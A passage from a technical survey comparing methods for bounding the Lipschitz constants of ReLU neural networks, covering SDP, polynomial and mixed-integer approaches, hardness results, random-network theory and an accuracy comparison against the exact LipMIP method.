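Deeper networks need a diagonal matrix of multipliers for each hidden layer, and the large matrix has one row for each input and each hidden neuron. Computing time rises steeply with network size. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one multiplier per neuron, took Fazlyab and colleagues 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. LipSDP-Layer, which uses one multiplier per layer, took 473 seconds for the larger network, but its bound is at best equally tight. Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded a network of 500 layers with 100 neurons each in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the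 pieces' bounds. The product is a valid bound, but each split adds looseness, as multiplying the bounds of single layers does.

Fazlyab and colleagues measure tightness against the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound. For a ReLU network, this is the Jacobian norm when every neuron is active. The naive lower bound is always a lower bound on F, but it can exceed K because there may be no input that activates every neuron. For the dead-zone network it is 2, twice the true constant. A LipSDP bound close to the naive lower bound has little relaxation slack but may have a lot of reachability slack.

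### The variant that is not a certificate

The 2019 paper also describes a third version, LipSDP-Network, which adds a constraint for each pair of neurons and which Fazlyab and colleagues present as the most accurate. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, state that the claim behind it is false, and they credit a counterexample to Pauli and colleagues. The extra constraint for neurons i and j is

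$$(\delta z_i-\delta z_j)\big((\delta v_i-\delta v_j)-(\delta z_i-\delta z_j)\big)\ \ge\ 0$$

The inequality would be correct if the difference between the two neurons' changes obeyed the same slope limits as a single neuron. But two neurons with the same activation function can respond differently to the same change if they start from different points. Suppose the input to one ReLU rises from 0 to 1 while the input to another rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs change by 1, but only the first output changes, also by 1. The left-hand side of the inequality is then 1 × (0 − 1) = −1.

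For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x−1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both neurons receive the same input change δx, and the output change is δz₁ − δz₂. The false constraint then becomes −(δz₁ − δz₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the output change to be zero. LipSDP-Network therefore accepts any positive ρ and "certifies" that the function is almost constant. With one multiplier per neuron, LipSDP correctly returns 1.

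Values computed with LipSDP-Network are therefore not certified upper bounds. This includes the values in the plot where Fazlyab and colleagues couple more and more pairs of neurons in a 100-neuron network. Their main comparison on MNIST is unaffected because it uses LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer.

### Faster relatives of LipSDP

Syed and Hu write the LipSDP inequality as a recursion through the layers. Suppose the input changes by a vector of length at most 1. The recursion carries forward a matrix Mₖ for which the resulting change δz in the numbers entering layer k satisfies δzᵀMₖδz ≤ 1. Geometrically, δz stays inside an ellipsoid. At the input M₁ is the identity and the ellipsoid is a ball, and each hidden layer then updates it by

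$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k$$

Any diagonal matrix Λₖ is allowed as long as M_{k+1} has only positive eigenvalues. If ℓ is the last hidden layer, the bound U is the greatest length to which the final weight matrix can stretch a point of the last ellipsoid:

$$U=\sqrt{\sigma_{\max}\!\left(W_{\ell+1}M_{\ell+1}^{-1}W_{\ell+1}^\top\right)}$$

where σ_max denotes the largest singular value. Every allowed choice of the Λₖ is a feasible point of LipSDP, meaning a set of multipliers that satisfies its inequality without necessarily giving the smallest ρ. The resulting bound is valid but never tighter than LipSDP's. Syed and Hu show that the layer product is also a feasible point, so LipSDP is never looser than the layer product.

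ECLipsE, a method from 2024, chooses each Λₖ by solving a small semidefinite program. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes this program in a review of such methods. The program finds the ellipsoid that the next weight matrix stretches least. For networks with one hidden layer, this gives the same bound as LipSDP. In deeper networks, each choice accounts only for the next weight matrix, so it may be a poor one for later layers. Computing time grows linearly with depth, and memory use doesn't grow with depth.

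ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small program with a formula, setting Λₖ to the identity divided by σ_max(WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ). The bound can't exceed the layer product, because each ellipsoid fits inside the ball that a layer product would carry forward. But the formula doesn't use the next weight matrix. The absolute-value and dead-zone networks have the same first matrix, so ECLipsE-Fast uses the same Λ for both. Its bound for the dead-zone network is 2, the same as LipSDP's, but its bound for the absolute-value network is √2 (about 1.41), while LipSDP's is 1.

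Syed and Hu correct some of this by multiplying the formula for Λₖ by an adjustable factor c between 0 and 2, a version they call ECLipsE-SN. For the absolute-value network, the bound becomes √(2/c), which approaches 1 as c approaches 2. For the dead-zone network, the best choice is still c = 1. Nobody knows the best value for a given network in advance, so Syed and Hu suggest trying several.

The other formulas come from rewriting the condition on Λₖ as Λₖ⁻¹ ≻ ½WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ, which means that a diagonal matrix minus a known matrix must have only positive eigenvalues. ECLipsE-GC guarantees this by comparing each diagonal entry with the sum of the absolute values in its row, which avoids computing a singular value. ECLipsE-GCS rescales the rows and columns first. ECLipsE-Shift subtracts a diagonal matrix before taking the largest singular value. On three-layer MNIST networks and random networks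 of 20 to 100 layers, the best of the four bounds was usually between 3% and 9% below ECLipsE-Fast. No formula gave the smallest bound in every case, but all of them are valid, so one can compute every bound and keep the smallest.

Inaccurate power iteration is also less of a problem for these recursions than for the layer product. If ECLipsE-Fast underestimates a singular value in a hidden layer by less than half, Λₖ still satisfies the condition and the certificate remains valid, provided the following steps use the same Λₖ. Only the last singular value, which gives U, needs an upper bound.

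EP-LipSDP, which Wang, Seiler and colleagues also review, saves memory without changing LipSDP's optimal bound. It rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem, which gradient-type methods can solve with much less memory than a standard semidefinite solver needs.

All these bounds are global and ignore the biases. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extend their ECLipsE method to a ball of inputs. They run the network, including its biases, at the center of the ball to find the value entering each neuron. The recursion gives a Lipschitz bound for that value, and multiplying the bound by the ball's radius limits how far the value can move within the ball. If the resulting range lies entirely above or below zero, the ReLU's slope is fixed at 1 or 0. They prove that narrower slope ranges never make the optimal LipSDP bound worse.

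For the dead-zone network on the interval from 2 to 4, the method finds that the first neuron is always on and the second always off. The bound is then 1, which is exact. On the interval from −2 to 2, either neuron might be on or off, so both slopes are free again and the bound is 2. The ranges describe each neuron separately, so they don't show that the two are never on together.

The fast closed-form version of this method uses local information about neurons that are always off, but for neurons that are always on, it widens the slope range from exactly 1 back to [0, 1].

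### Polynomial bounds

LiPopt, the method in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, treats the formal constant as the maximum of a polynomial. For a network with one output and d weight matrices,

$$F=\max\Big\{t^\top W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(s_1)\,W_2^\top\cdots\mathrm{diag}(s_{d-1})\,W_d^\top\ :\ 0\le s_i\le 1,\ \|t\|\le 1\Big\}$$

The vector t is a direction in which the input moves. The polynomial is t(s₁ − s₂) for the absolute-value network and t(s₁ + s₂) for the dead-zone network.

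To prove that a number λ is at least the maximum, LiPopt writes λ minus the polynomial as a sum of terms that obviously can't be negative. After replacing t with s₀ = (t+1)/2, every variable lies between 0 and 1, so any product of factors of the form s and 1 − s is at least zero. For the absolute-value network, one such sum is

$$1-t(s_1-s_2)=s_0(1-s_1)+s_0s_2+(1-s_0)s_1+(1-s_0)(1-s_2)$$

Multiplying out confirms the equation, and the right-hand side is plainly nonnegative, which proves that the constant is at most 1.

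If the products may have degree up to k, finding the smallest λ with such a sum is a linear program. k must be at least d, the degree of the polynomial. Every such k gives a valid bound, so one can stop at any of them. As k increases, the bounds never increase, and they converge to F. But the number of products grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of variables. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has about 1.5 million products at k = 2 and 930 million at k = 3.

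Sparsity reduces these numbers. If two variables never occur in the same term of the polynomial, the proof can often omit products that contain both. LiPopt therefore forms one group of variables for each neuron in the last hidden layer and uses only products within a group. Each group contains that neuron and all the earlier ones that feed into it. In a convolutional network, the groups are small because each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer. In a fully connected network, every group contains almost all the variables, so the reduction is modest. When some weights are zero, the bounds computed with this grouping may no longer be guaranteed to converge to F, but they remain valid.

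LiPopt's definition of a network has no biases, and its theorem requires a differentiable activation function, which excludes ReLU. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, include both ReLU and the biases by describing each neuron with polynomial constraints. If v is the number entering the neuron, z the output and u the slope, the constraints are

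$$z(z-v)=0,\quad z\ge v,\quad z\ge 0,\qquad u(u-1)=0,\quad (u-\tfrac12)\,v\ge 0$$

The first three constraints make z equal ReLU(v). The last two require u to be 0 or 1, with u = 1 when v is positive and u = 0 when v is negative. Because v includes the bias, the slopes can no longer be chosen freely. In the dead-zone network, u₁ = 1 requires x ≥ 1 and u₂ = 1 requires x ≤ −1, so they cannot both be 1, and the maximum of the polynomial is the true constant, 1.

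The encoding allows either slope when v is zero. For the function I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section, it allows a slope of 2 at x = 0, although the function's true Lipschitz constant is 1. Chen and colleagues prove that this can make the bound too high but never too low.

Chen and colleagues solve the problem with a hierarchy of semidefinite programs. Each program treats products of variables, such as u₁x, as new variables and arranges them in a matrix. It requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues, as would be true of genuine products. Higher levels include products of higher degree, and on a bounded region their bounds get arbitrarily close to the true maximum. The matrices also grow quickly. With 784 inputs, the second level needs matrices with about 309,000 rows even after the best possible grouping of variables. Chen and colleagues reduce this size by weakening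 the few constraints that link many variables. They call the approach heuristic, but unlike Greedy SeqLip it still yields a valid upper bound, because weakening a constraint cannot lower the maximum.

For a network with 80 inputs and one fully connected hidden layer of 80 neurons, the second-level program took about 10 seconds. LiPopt took 71 seconds at degree 3 and gave a looser bound, and it ran out of memory at degree 4. On a sparser network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons, LiPopt finished at degree 4 but took almost eight hours.

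### LipMIP and LipLP

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes K exactly on a bounded region by means of a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The method first finds limits l and h for the number v entering the neuron anywhere in the region. If l is negative and h positive, linear constraints describe the forward pass through the ReLU:

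$$z\ge 0,\quad z\ge v,\quad z\le h\,a,\quad z\le v-l(1-a)$$

The constraints force z = v when a = 1 and z = 0 when a = 0. If the range from l to h doesn't contain zero, the neuron's state is known and a is a constant. More neurons are fixed this way in small regions, so the computation is easier there.

The backward pass computes the gradient from the output towards the input. At each neuron it multiplies an incoming number g by the slope a. A product of two variables isn't linear, but given limits g₋ and g₊ for g, four linear inequalities describe the result y exactly:

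$$g_-a\le y\le g_+a,\qquad g-g_+(1-a)\le y\le g-g_-(1-a)$$

With a = 0 they give y = 0, and with a = 1 they give y = g. Both passes use the same a, so the program can only combine slopes that some input in the region produces. The biases enter through v. The program then maximizes the norm of the gradient. The Euclidean norm can't be expressed in a linear program, so LipMIP measures input changes in ℓ∞ or ℓ1, for which the gradient's norm is a sum or a maximum of absolute values, respectively. The result is exact for networks in general position, the condition from the previous section that rules out cases such as I(x).

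A solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program whose maximum is at least K. It then picks a neuron, splits the problem into one part with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and keeps splitting the parts. The largest maximum among the unfinished parts, or the best solution found so far if that is larger, is always an upper bound on K. The solver can therefore stop early and still give a valid certificate, and any solution it has found gives a lower bound. Running to the end may take time exponential in the number of neurons whose state isn't fixed.

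LipLP stops at the first linear program, before any splitting. On the interval from −3 to 3, the input to each neuron of the dead-zone network lies between −4 and 2. LipMIP rules out a₁ and a₂ both being 1, so it returns the true constant of 1. LipLP lets them be fractions, and its constraints allow a₁ + a₂ to reach 1.5, which becomes its bound. This is lower than LipSDP's bound of 2 because the biases still have some effect on LipLP's constraints. On the interval from −R to R, the LipLP bound is 2 − 2/(R+1), which approaches 2 as the interval grows and is 1.8 at R = 9.

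### Requirements compared

The table lists network sizes for which researchers have computed bounds, or sizes inferred from how much computation the method needs. Faster computers would raise some of them.

| Method | Norm | Region | Uses biases | Guarantee | Feasible size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | Usually ℓ2 | Global | No | Valid if no layer norm is underestimated | Almost any |
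| SeqLip, exact | ℓ2 | Global | No | Valid | About 20 neurons per layer |
| Greedy SeqLip | ℓ2 | Global | No | None | AlexNet |
| LipSDP-Neuron, LipSDP-Layer | ℓ2 | Global | No | Valid, never below F | A few thousand hidden neurons; 50,000 if split |
| LipSDP-Network | ℓ2 | Global | No | None | About 100 hidden neurons |
| ECLipsE | ℓ2 | Global | No | Valid, never tighter than LipSDP | Deep networks of moderate width |
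| ECLipsE-Fast and closed-form variants | ℓ2 | Global | No | Valid, never tighter than LipSDP | At least 100 layers of 160 neurons |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | ℓ2 | Ball | Yes, to narrow slope ranges | Valid on the ball | Deep networks of moderate width |
| LiPopt | ℓ∞; other norms possible | Global or local | Not in the global bound | Valid at every level, converges to F if the grouping is suitable | About 80 hidden neurons at degree 3 |
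| Chen and colleagues | ℓ∞; other norms possible | Global or local | Yes | Valid at every level | About 80 hidden neurons |
| LipMIP | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | Bounded | Yes | Exact if finished, valid if stopped early | Tens of hidden neurons |
| LipLP | ℓ1 or ℓ∞ | Bounded | Yes, with losses | Valid | Larger than LipMIP; one linear program |

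## What proofs and constructed networks show about the gap

Kuang and colleagues isolate what makes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a loose bound by building networks small enough to work out their true constants by hand. They prove that the product bound is exact when an activation layer comes directly before or after one square linear layer, except possibly for a negligible set of weights. The bound can become loose when the activation layer has a linear layer on each side, and a network needs at least that structure to approximate arbitrary functions.

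### Dead neurons

One of the constructed networks has a dead neuron, meaning one that outputs zero for every input. The network computes y = ReLU(1000x) and then z = ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, −1000y is never positive, and z is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is one million.

An SDP bound is no tighter. If the slopes s₁ and s₂ vary freely, the Jacobian is −1,000,000·s₁s₂, so the formal constant F is also one million, and LipSDP never goes below F. The bound is loose here because LipSDP ignores the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. LipSDP also ignores biases, but this network has none.

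Methods that track the range of each neuron do use this fact, but can still fail in this example. At x = 0 both neurons sit at their kinks, so the network is not in general position, and LipMIP could assign a slope of 1 to both and return one million. Giving the second neuron a slightly negative bias would remove the ambiguity.

Kuang and colleagues also describe a neuron that is steep only while an earlier neuron's output z lies between two values a and b:

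$$\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b-a-\mathrm{ReLU}(z-a)\big)$$

If α is a million, the neuron has slope −1,000,000 when z is in that window and slope 0 otherwise. Even a rough estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant requires finding out whether the earlier layers ever produce a value in the window.

### Biases

Biases can decide whether neurons add up or cancel. For an even number d of hidden neurons, take

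$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}(-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_i)$$

Both weight matrices have norm √d, so the product bound is d. If every bias is 1, the terms cancel in pairs and K = 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, the function has slope −d/2 between −1 and 1, so K = d/2. The formal constant is d/2 in both cases, and so is LipSDP's bound, by the same calculation as for the absolute-value network. LipSDP's bound is therefore exact when the biases alternate and infinitely loose when they are all 1.

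However, an arbitrarily small change in the biases makes the infinite factor finite. If the half of the neurons with one sign keep a bias of 1 and the half with the opposite sign have a bias of 1 − ε, the slopes cancel everywhere except on an interval of length ε, where f has slope −d/2. K then jumps from 0 to d/2 however small ε is, although |f| never exceeds εd/2.

With smooth activations, the gap in the same construction is less sensitive to small parameter changes. Kuang and colleagues use m copies of tanh(x) − tanh(x + t), for which the product bound is 2m and the formal constant F is m. At t = 0.01 the true constant is about 0.0077m, so F is about 130 times too high, and a slightly different t would change that ratio only slightly. With sine activations, whose slopes range from −1 to 1, 2d neurons can have a true constant of 2d, equal to the product bound, or of 0 if consecutive biases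 differ by π.

*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* notes that a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant is never smaller than that of the same network with all biases set to zero. Far from the origin the biases hardly matter, so the network's slopes there are nearly those of the bias-free version. The norm of a Jacobian of the bias-free version is therefore a valid lower bound on the original network's constant.

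Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) prove in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output, K is at least half the norm of the product W₂W₁. Their proof follows a line through the input space in the direction that W₂W₁ stretches most. Some of the neurons are on at one end of the line and the rest are on at the other, so the slopes at the two ends add up to the norm of W₂W₁, and one of them must be at least half of it. The factor of one half is the best possible, because the dead-zone network has a matrix product of 2 and a true constant of 1. Fazlyab and colleagues call the norm of W₂W₁ the naive lower bound. Half of it is a valid lower bound on K for these networks, but the dead-neuron network shows that this fails with a second hidden layer.

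### Rescaling

For any positive α, ReLU(αt) = α·ReLU(t), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and multiplying its outgoing weights by α does not change what the network computes. Doing this to one neuron of the absolute-value network with α = 1,000 changes the norms of the two weight matrices from √2 each to about 1 and about 1,000. The network still computes |x|, but its product bound rises from 2 to about 1,000. Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

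LipSDP-Neuron avoids this problem because its separate multiplier for each neuron can compensate for the change of scale. LipSDP-Layer has only one multiplier per layer, so rescaling can make its bound worse. Rescaling doesn't change the formal constant, so any increase it causes in the product bound is relaxation slack.

Rescaling can also lower the product bound. Kuang and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST until it reached 97% test accuracy, then searched for the scale factors that minimize the layer product. Every rescaled network computes the same function, so its product is a valid bound even if the search stops early.

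| Bound | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 26.78 | not reported |
| Layer product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

They conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the SDP method's advantage. This is true in absolute terms, since rescaling removes 4.84 of the 8.90 by which ECLipsE lowers the bound. As a ratio, the share is just under half, because rescaling tightens the bound by a factor of 1.22 and ECLipsE by 1.50. They add that the difference nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, but give no figures. They also don't report a lower bound for the network, so the experiment doesn't show how loose ECLipsE's bound of 17.88 is.

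Rescaling a network cannot bring its layer product below the LipSDP-Neuron bound. For the absolute-value network, no choice of scale factors brings the product below 2, while LipSDP gives a bound of 1.

### How hard the true constant is to compute

If a problem is NP-hard, an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) would prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Scaman and Virmaux start their proof for Lipschitz constants from a problem already known to be NP-hard. Given n linearly independent vectors hᵢ, choose numbers s₁ to sₙ between 0 and 1 that maximize

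$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i^\top s)^2$$

These vectors are the columns of the first weight matrix, and the network adds up its hidden neurons. When the ReLU slopes are s, the gradient has entries hᵢᵀs, so its squared norm is the sum above. Because the first matrix is invertible, every activation pattern occurs at some input, so F equals K. The only difficulty in this case is finding the pattern that gives the largest gradient norm.

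For a network with few inputs, one can find the exact Lipschitz constant by computing the gradient in every region where the network is linear. A hidden layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d such regions, so 1,000 neurons can give about a million regions for two inputs but 10^30 for ten. In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove that, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, no algorithm can compute the Euclidean constant in time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on d. This holds even for networks that simply add up ReLUs without biases, which are convex and therefore easy to minimize.

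For networks with one hidden layer, the problem is easier if an approximate answer is acceptable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give a randomized approximation algorithm whose running time has the desired form. But Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana show that, again unless FPT = W[1], the running time can't also be polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted relative error.

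Approximating K within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers. Applying a ReLU to the output of a bias-free network with one hidden layer gives such a network. If the original output is never positive, the added ReLU is dead, so the new network is constant and K = 0. Otherwise, K is positive. An approximation within any constant factor would distinguish these two cases, and Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether the original output is ever positive is NP-hard.

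The Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to approximate even when the network takes a single number as input. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs (2026)* proves this with the function ReLU(2x) − 2ReLU(2x−1), which folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half. Folding it n times makes 2ⁿ pieces, one for every way of setting n true-or-false variables. Further layers make the network's steepest slope depend on the largest number of conditions in a logical formula that any one setting satisfies. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor smaller than 22/21 of the true constant, an error of about 5%.

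### Inapproximability after the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Jordan and Dimakis proved that, for input changes measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate K within a factor of d^(1−c), for any constant c > 0. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of that hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow described the same month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The theorem is still correct as a conditional statement, but it no longer rules out any algorithm as stated because its assumption is false. The proof works just as well from the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP.

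The proof encodes the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two joined by an edge. For a graph with n vertices, the network has n inputs. It first passes each one through ψ(t) = ReLU(t+1) − ReLU(t−1) − 1, which clamps it between −1 and 1. For each vertex i with kᵢ neighbors, a second-layer neuron then receives

$$v_i=\psi(x_i)-\sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i}\psi(x_j)-(k_i+1-\varepsilon)$$

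The first kᵢ + 1 terms are each at most 1, so the neuron is on only if xᵢ is close to 1 and all the neighbors' inputs are close to −1. Two adjacent vertices can't meet this condition at the same time, so the vertices whose neurons are on always form an independent set.

The network's output is the sum of ReLU(vᵢ)/(kᵢ+1). Each active neuron adds at most 1 to the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and exactly 1 if none of its inputs has reached the flat part of the clamp. The contributions don't cancel, because an input near 1 can only raise the output and an input near −1 can only lower it. The largest gradient norm, which is the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant, is therefore exactly the size of the largest independent set. A variant with one extra input covers the ℓ1 constant.

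David Zuckerman proved in 2006 that approximating the size of the largest independent set within a factor of n^(1−c) is NP-hard for every c > 0. One can build the network from the graph in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm that approximated K within n^(1−c) would do the same for independent sets and prove that P = NP. The inapproximability result now assumes only that P ≠ NP, which is unproven, and doesn't need the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Froese and colleagues also cite it as an NP-hardness result.

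The d in the theorem must mean the number of inputs or the number of neurons, which is 3n. Jordan and Dimakis also describe d as the encoding size of the network, but the proof gives a weaker result under that definition. A dense graph leads to about n² weights, so the factor is only slightly below the square root of the encoding size.

Two other results, both written before the refutation, do depend on the hypothesis. Froese and colleagues used it to argue that listing all the linear regions is essentially the fastest exact method, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana used it to derive an explicit minimum running time. Both results remain correct as conditional statements, but they no longer rule out faster algorithms. The theorems that assume FPT ≠ W[1] are unaffected, because although FPT = W[1] would imply that the hypothesis is false, nobody has proved the converse.

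All these theorems are about the worst case. They rule out a fast method that is accurate for every network, but a trained network may be much easier to bound than the ones in the proofs.

### What an SDP guarantees with one hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Wang and colleagues prove that an SDP bound exceeds the formal constant by at most a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.253, for the Euclidean norm. For ℓ∞, the factor is at most Grothendieck's constant, which is not known exactly but is below 1.783.

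For these networks, F is the largest norm of As, where each entry of s is 0 or 1 and each column of A holds one neuron's incoming weights multiplied by its outgoing weight. Substituting s = (1+t)/2 turns the unknowns into signs tᵢ = ±1. In the Euclidean case, F² is then the maximum of a quadratic expression in the signs (with one extra sign to handle the constant term). The SDP replaces each product tᵢtⱼ with an entry Xᵢⱼ of a matrix that has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. These matrices include all those produced by a choice of signs and many others, so the SDP's maximum can exceed F².

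Converting the SDP's solution X back into signs limits how far the SDP's value can exceed F². The signs are those of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with covariance matrix X, and the product of signs i and j averages (2/π)·arcsin(Xᵢⱼ). Yurii Nesterov showed in 1998 that the quadratic expression keeps at least 2/π of the SDP's value on average, so some choice of signs must reach at least that much. F² is therefore at least 2/π times the SDP's value, and taking square roots gives the factor √(π/2).

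Wang and colleagues show that LipSDP-Neuron is the dual of their Euclidean program, so it has the same guarantee. A polynomial-time method with a better guarantee is unlikely, because computing F is at least as hard as maximizing the norm of At over all choices of signs t, which is NP-hard to approximate within any factor below √(π/2). For ℓ∞, the matching result depends on the unproved unique games conjecture.

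The guarantee is relative to F, so it limits only the relaxation slack. For the network with d cancelling neurons, LipSDP's bound equals F, but its ratio to K is infinite. F equals K whenever the rows of the first weight matrix are linearly independent, because each activation pattern then occurs at some input, as in Scaman and Virmaux's proof. This requires at least as many input dimensions as hidden neurons. An MNIST network with one output and a single hidden layer of up to 784 neurons can meet the condition, and K is then at least 79% of LipSDP's bound. K is global, so the inputs that attain it may look nothing like handwritten digits.

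With more hidden layers, F becomes the maximum of a polynomial of higher degree, and Wang and colleagues prove no such factor.

### Random networks with one hidden layer

Geuchen and colleagues study ReLU networks with random weights, as they are before training. Each network has d inputs, one output and hidden layers of N neurons. The weights follow a version of He initialization, with a normal distribution of variance 2/N in every layer except the output layer, where the variance is 1. The factor of 2 offsets ReLU setting about half of the neurons to zero, so that a signal keeps its average squared length from layer to layer.

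With one hidden layer, K is provably very likely to lie between √d/(4√2) and C√d, where the constant C doesn't depend on the network's size. This holds for any width and almost any distribution of biases. The first matrix has norm close to √2·(1 + √(d/N)) and the second close to √N, so the layer product is about √2·(√N + √d), which keeps growing as the layer gets wider, while K does not.

Most of this gap is reachability slack. For a fixed direction in the input space, suppose each neuron's slope is 1 if the neuron raises the output in that direction and 0 otherwise. The contributions then add up to about √(2N)/π, or 0.45√N, so F is at least that large. For a very wide layer, the product bound is therefore at most about π times F, and the rest of the gap lies between F and K. With 10 inputs and 100,000 hidden neurons, the product bound is about 450 and F is at least about 140, while √d is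 only 3.2. LipSDP can't return less than F, so it is very loose here too.

A real input has only d coordinates with which to control N neurons, so it can't turn on only the neurons whose contributions have the same sign. At a typical input, half the neurons are on, and their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

### Random networks with many layers

A square N × N matrix with this initialization has norm close to 2√2, or about 2.83, so every square hidden layer multiplies the product bound by that factor. The gradient at a typical input keeps its size, because each matrix doubles the average squared length of the vector passing through it and the ReLU layer halves it. Ten square layers therefore multiply the ratio between the product bound and the typical gradient by (2√2)^10 = 32,768. The first and last layers multiply it by a further √2·(1 + √(N/d)), which is 2.83 when the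 width N equals the number of inputs d.

This ratio overstates the certificate's slack if the network is much steeper at some rare input than at a typical one. If the steepest slope were 100 times the typical one, the ratio of 33,000 would be the product of a 330-fold slack in the certificate and a 100-fold shortfall in the search.

Geuchen and colleagues could not rule out a very large shortfall. For deep networks they prove a lower bound of √d/4, provided that N is at least a constant times dL², where L is the number of hidden layers. Their upper bound on the expected value of K is

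$$C\,(2\sqrt2)^L\,\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\,\sqrt d$$

which grows with depth at least as fast as the layer product. This is no coincidence, since the proof itself uses the product of the hidden layers' norms to limit how large the gradient can be.

*Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* removes the exponential factor for very wide networks without biases. By controlling how much the gradient can change between nearby inputs, the proof shows that K is within a constant factor of √(d·ln(eL)). With ten square matrices connecting eleven hidden layers, √(ln(eL)) is 1.84. Up to the constant, K is therefore less than twice the typical gradient, and nearly all of the factor of 33,000 is real slack. With biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as the normal distribution, the upper bound is √d·(√L + √(ln N)) up to a constant,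 which still grows far more slowly than the layer product.

However, these networks have to be extremely wide. The upper bound for networks without biases requires the width N to be at least of the order of dL⁴·ln²(eL). For eleven hidden layers, that is about 170,000 times the number of inputs, multiplied by an unknown constant. At ordinary widths only the exponential upper bound applies, so how much of the 33,000 is slack remains unknown in theory.

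Scaman and Virmaux's loss of a factor of π per activation layer applies to a different kind of random network, in which each matrix stretches one direction much more than all others. If r is the ratio of a matrix's second-largest singular value to its largest, their theorem guarantees a loss of a factor of about 2.9 per layer at r = 0.01, 1.9 at r = 0.1 and 1.2 at r = 0.3, but gives no guarantee at r = 0.5. In a wide He-initialized layer the two largest singular values are almost equal, so the theorem doesn't apply to the factor of 2.83.

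## Small networks compared with the exact answer

An exact method computes K itself, so it can show how much of the gap between U and L lies above K and how much lies below. Jordan and Dimakis used the exact method LipMIP to measure the errors of seven other estimators.

### Seven estimators against LipMIP

The first comparison used 20 networks trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 20 neurons and two outputs. The exact ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of each network was computed on 20 balls with random centers and a radius of 0.1, so each pixel could change by up to 0.1. The second comparison used 20 networks trained on synthetic data with 10 inputs and two classes, and covered the whole unit cube. The data consisted of 2,000 random points in the cube. Twenty of them got random labels, and every other point got the label of the nearest of those 20. The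 main table lists these networks' hidden layers as 20, 30 and 20 neurons, but the appendix lists them as 20, 30 and 30.

One of the estimators, FastLip, identifies which neurons can't switch on or off within the region, then bounds each entry of the gradient separately by interval arithmetic. The errors below are averages relative to LipMIP's answer.

| Method | Guarantee | Error, MNIST | Seconds | Error, synthetic | Seconds |
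|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, 1,000 points | Lower bound | −41.96% | 0.33 | −32.68% | 0.30 |
| CLEVER | None | −36.97% | 20.6 | +28.45% | 1.8 |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0 | 69.2 | 0 | 38.8 |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39.39% | 0.23 | +362.43% | 0.03 |
| FastLip | Upper bound | +63.41% | 0.002 | +388.14% | 0.001 |
| LipSDP-Network | None | +113.92% | 20.6 | +39.07% | 2.7 |
| Greedy SeqLip | None | +119.53% | 0.02 | +98.98% | 0.02 |
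| Layer product | Upper bound | +212.68% | under 0.001 | +996.96% | under 0.001 |

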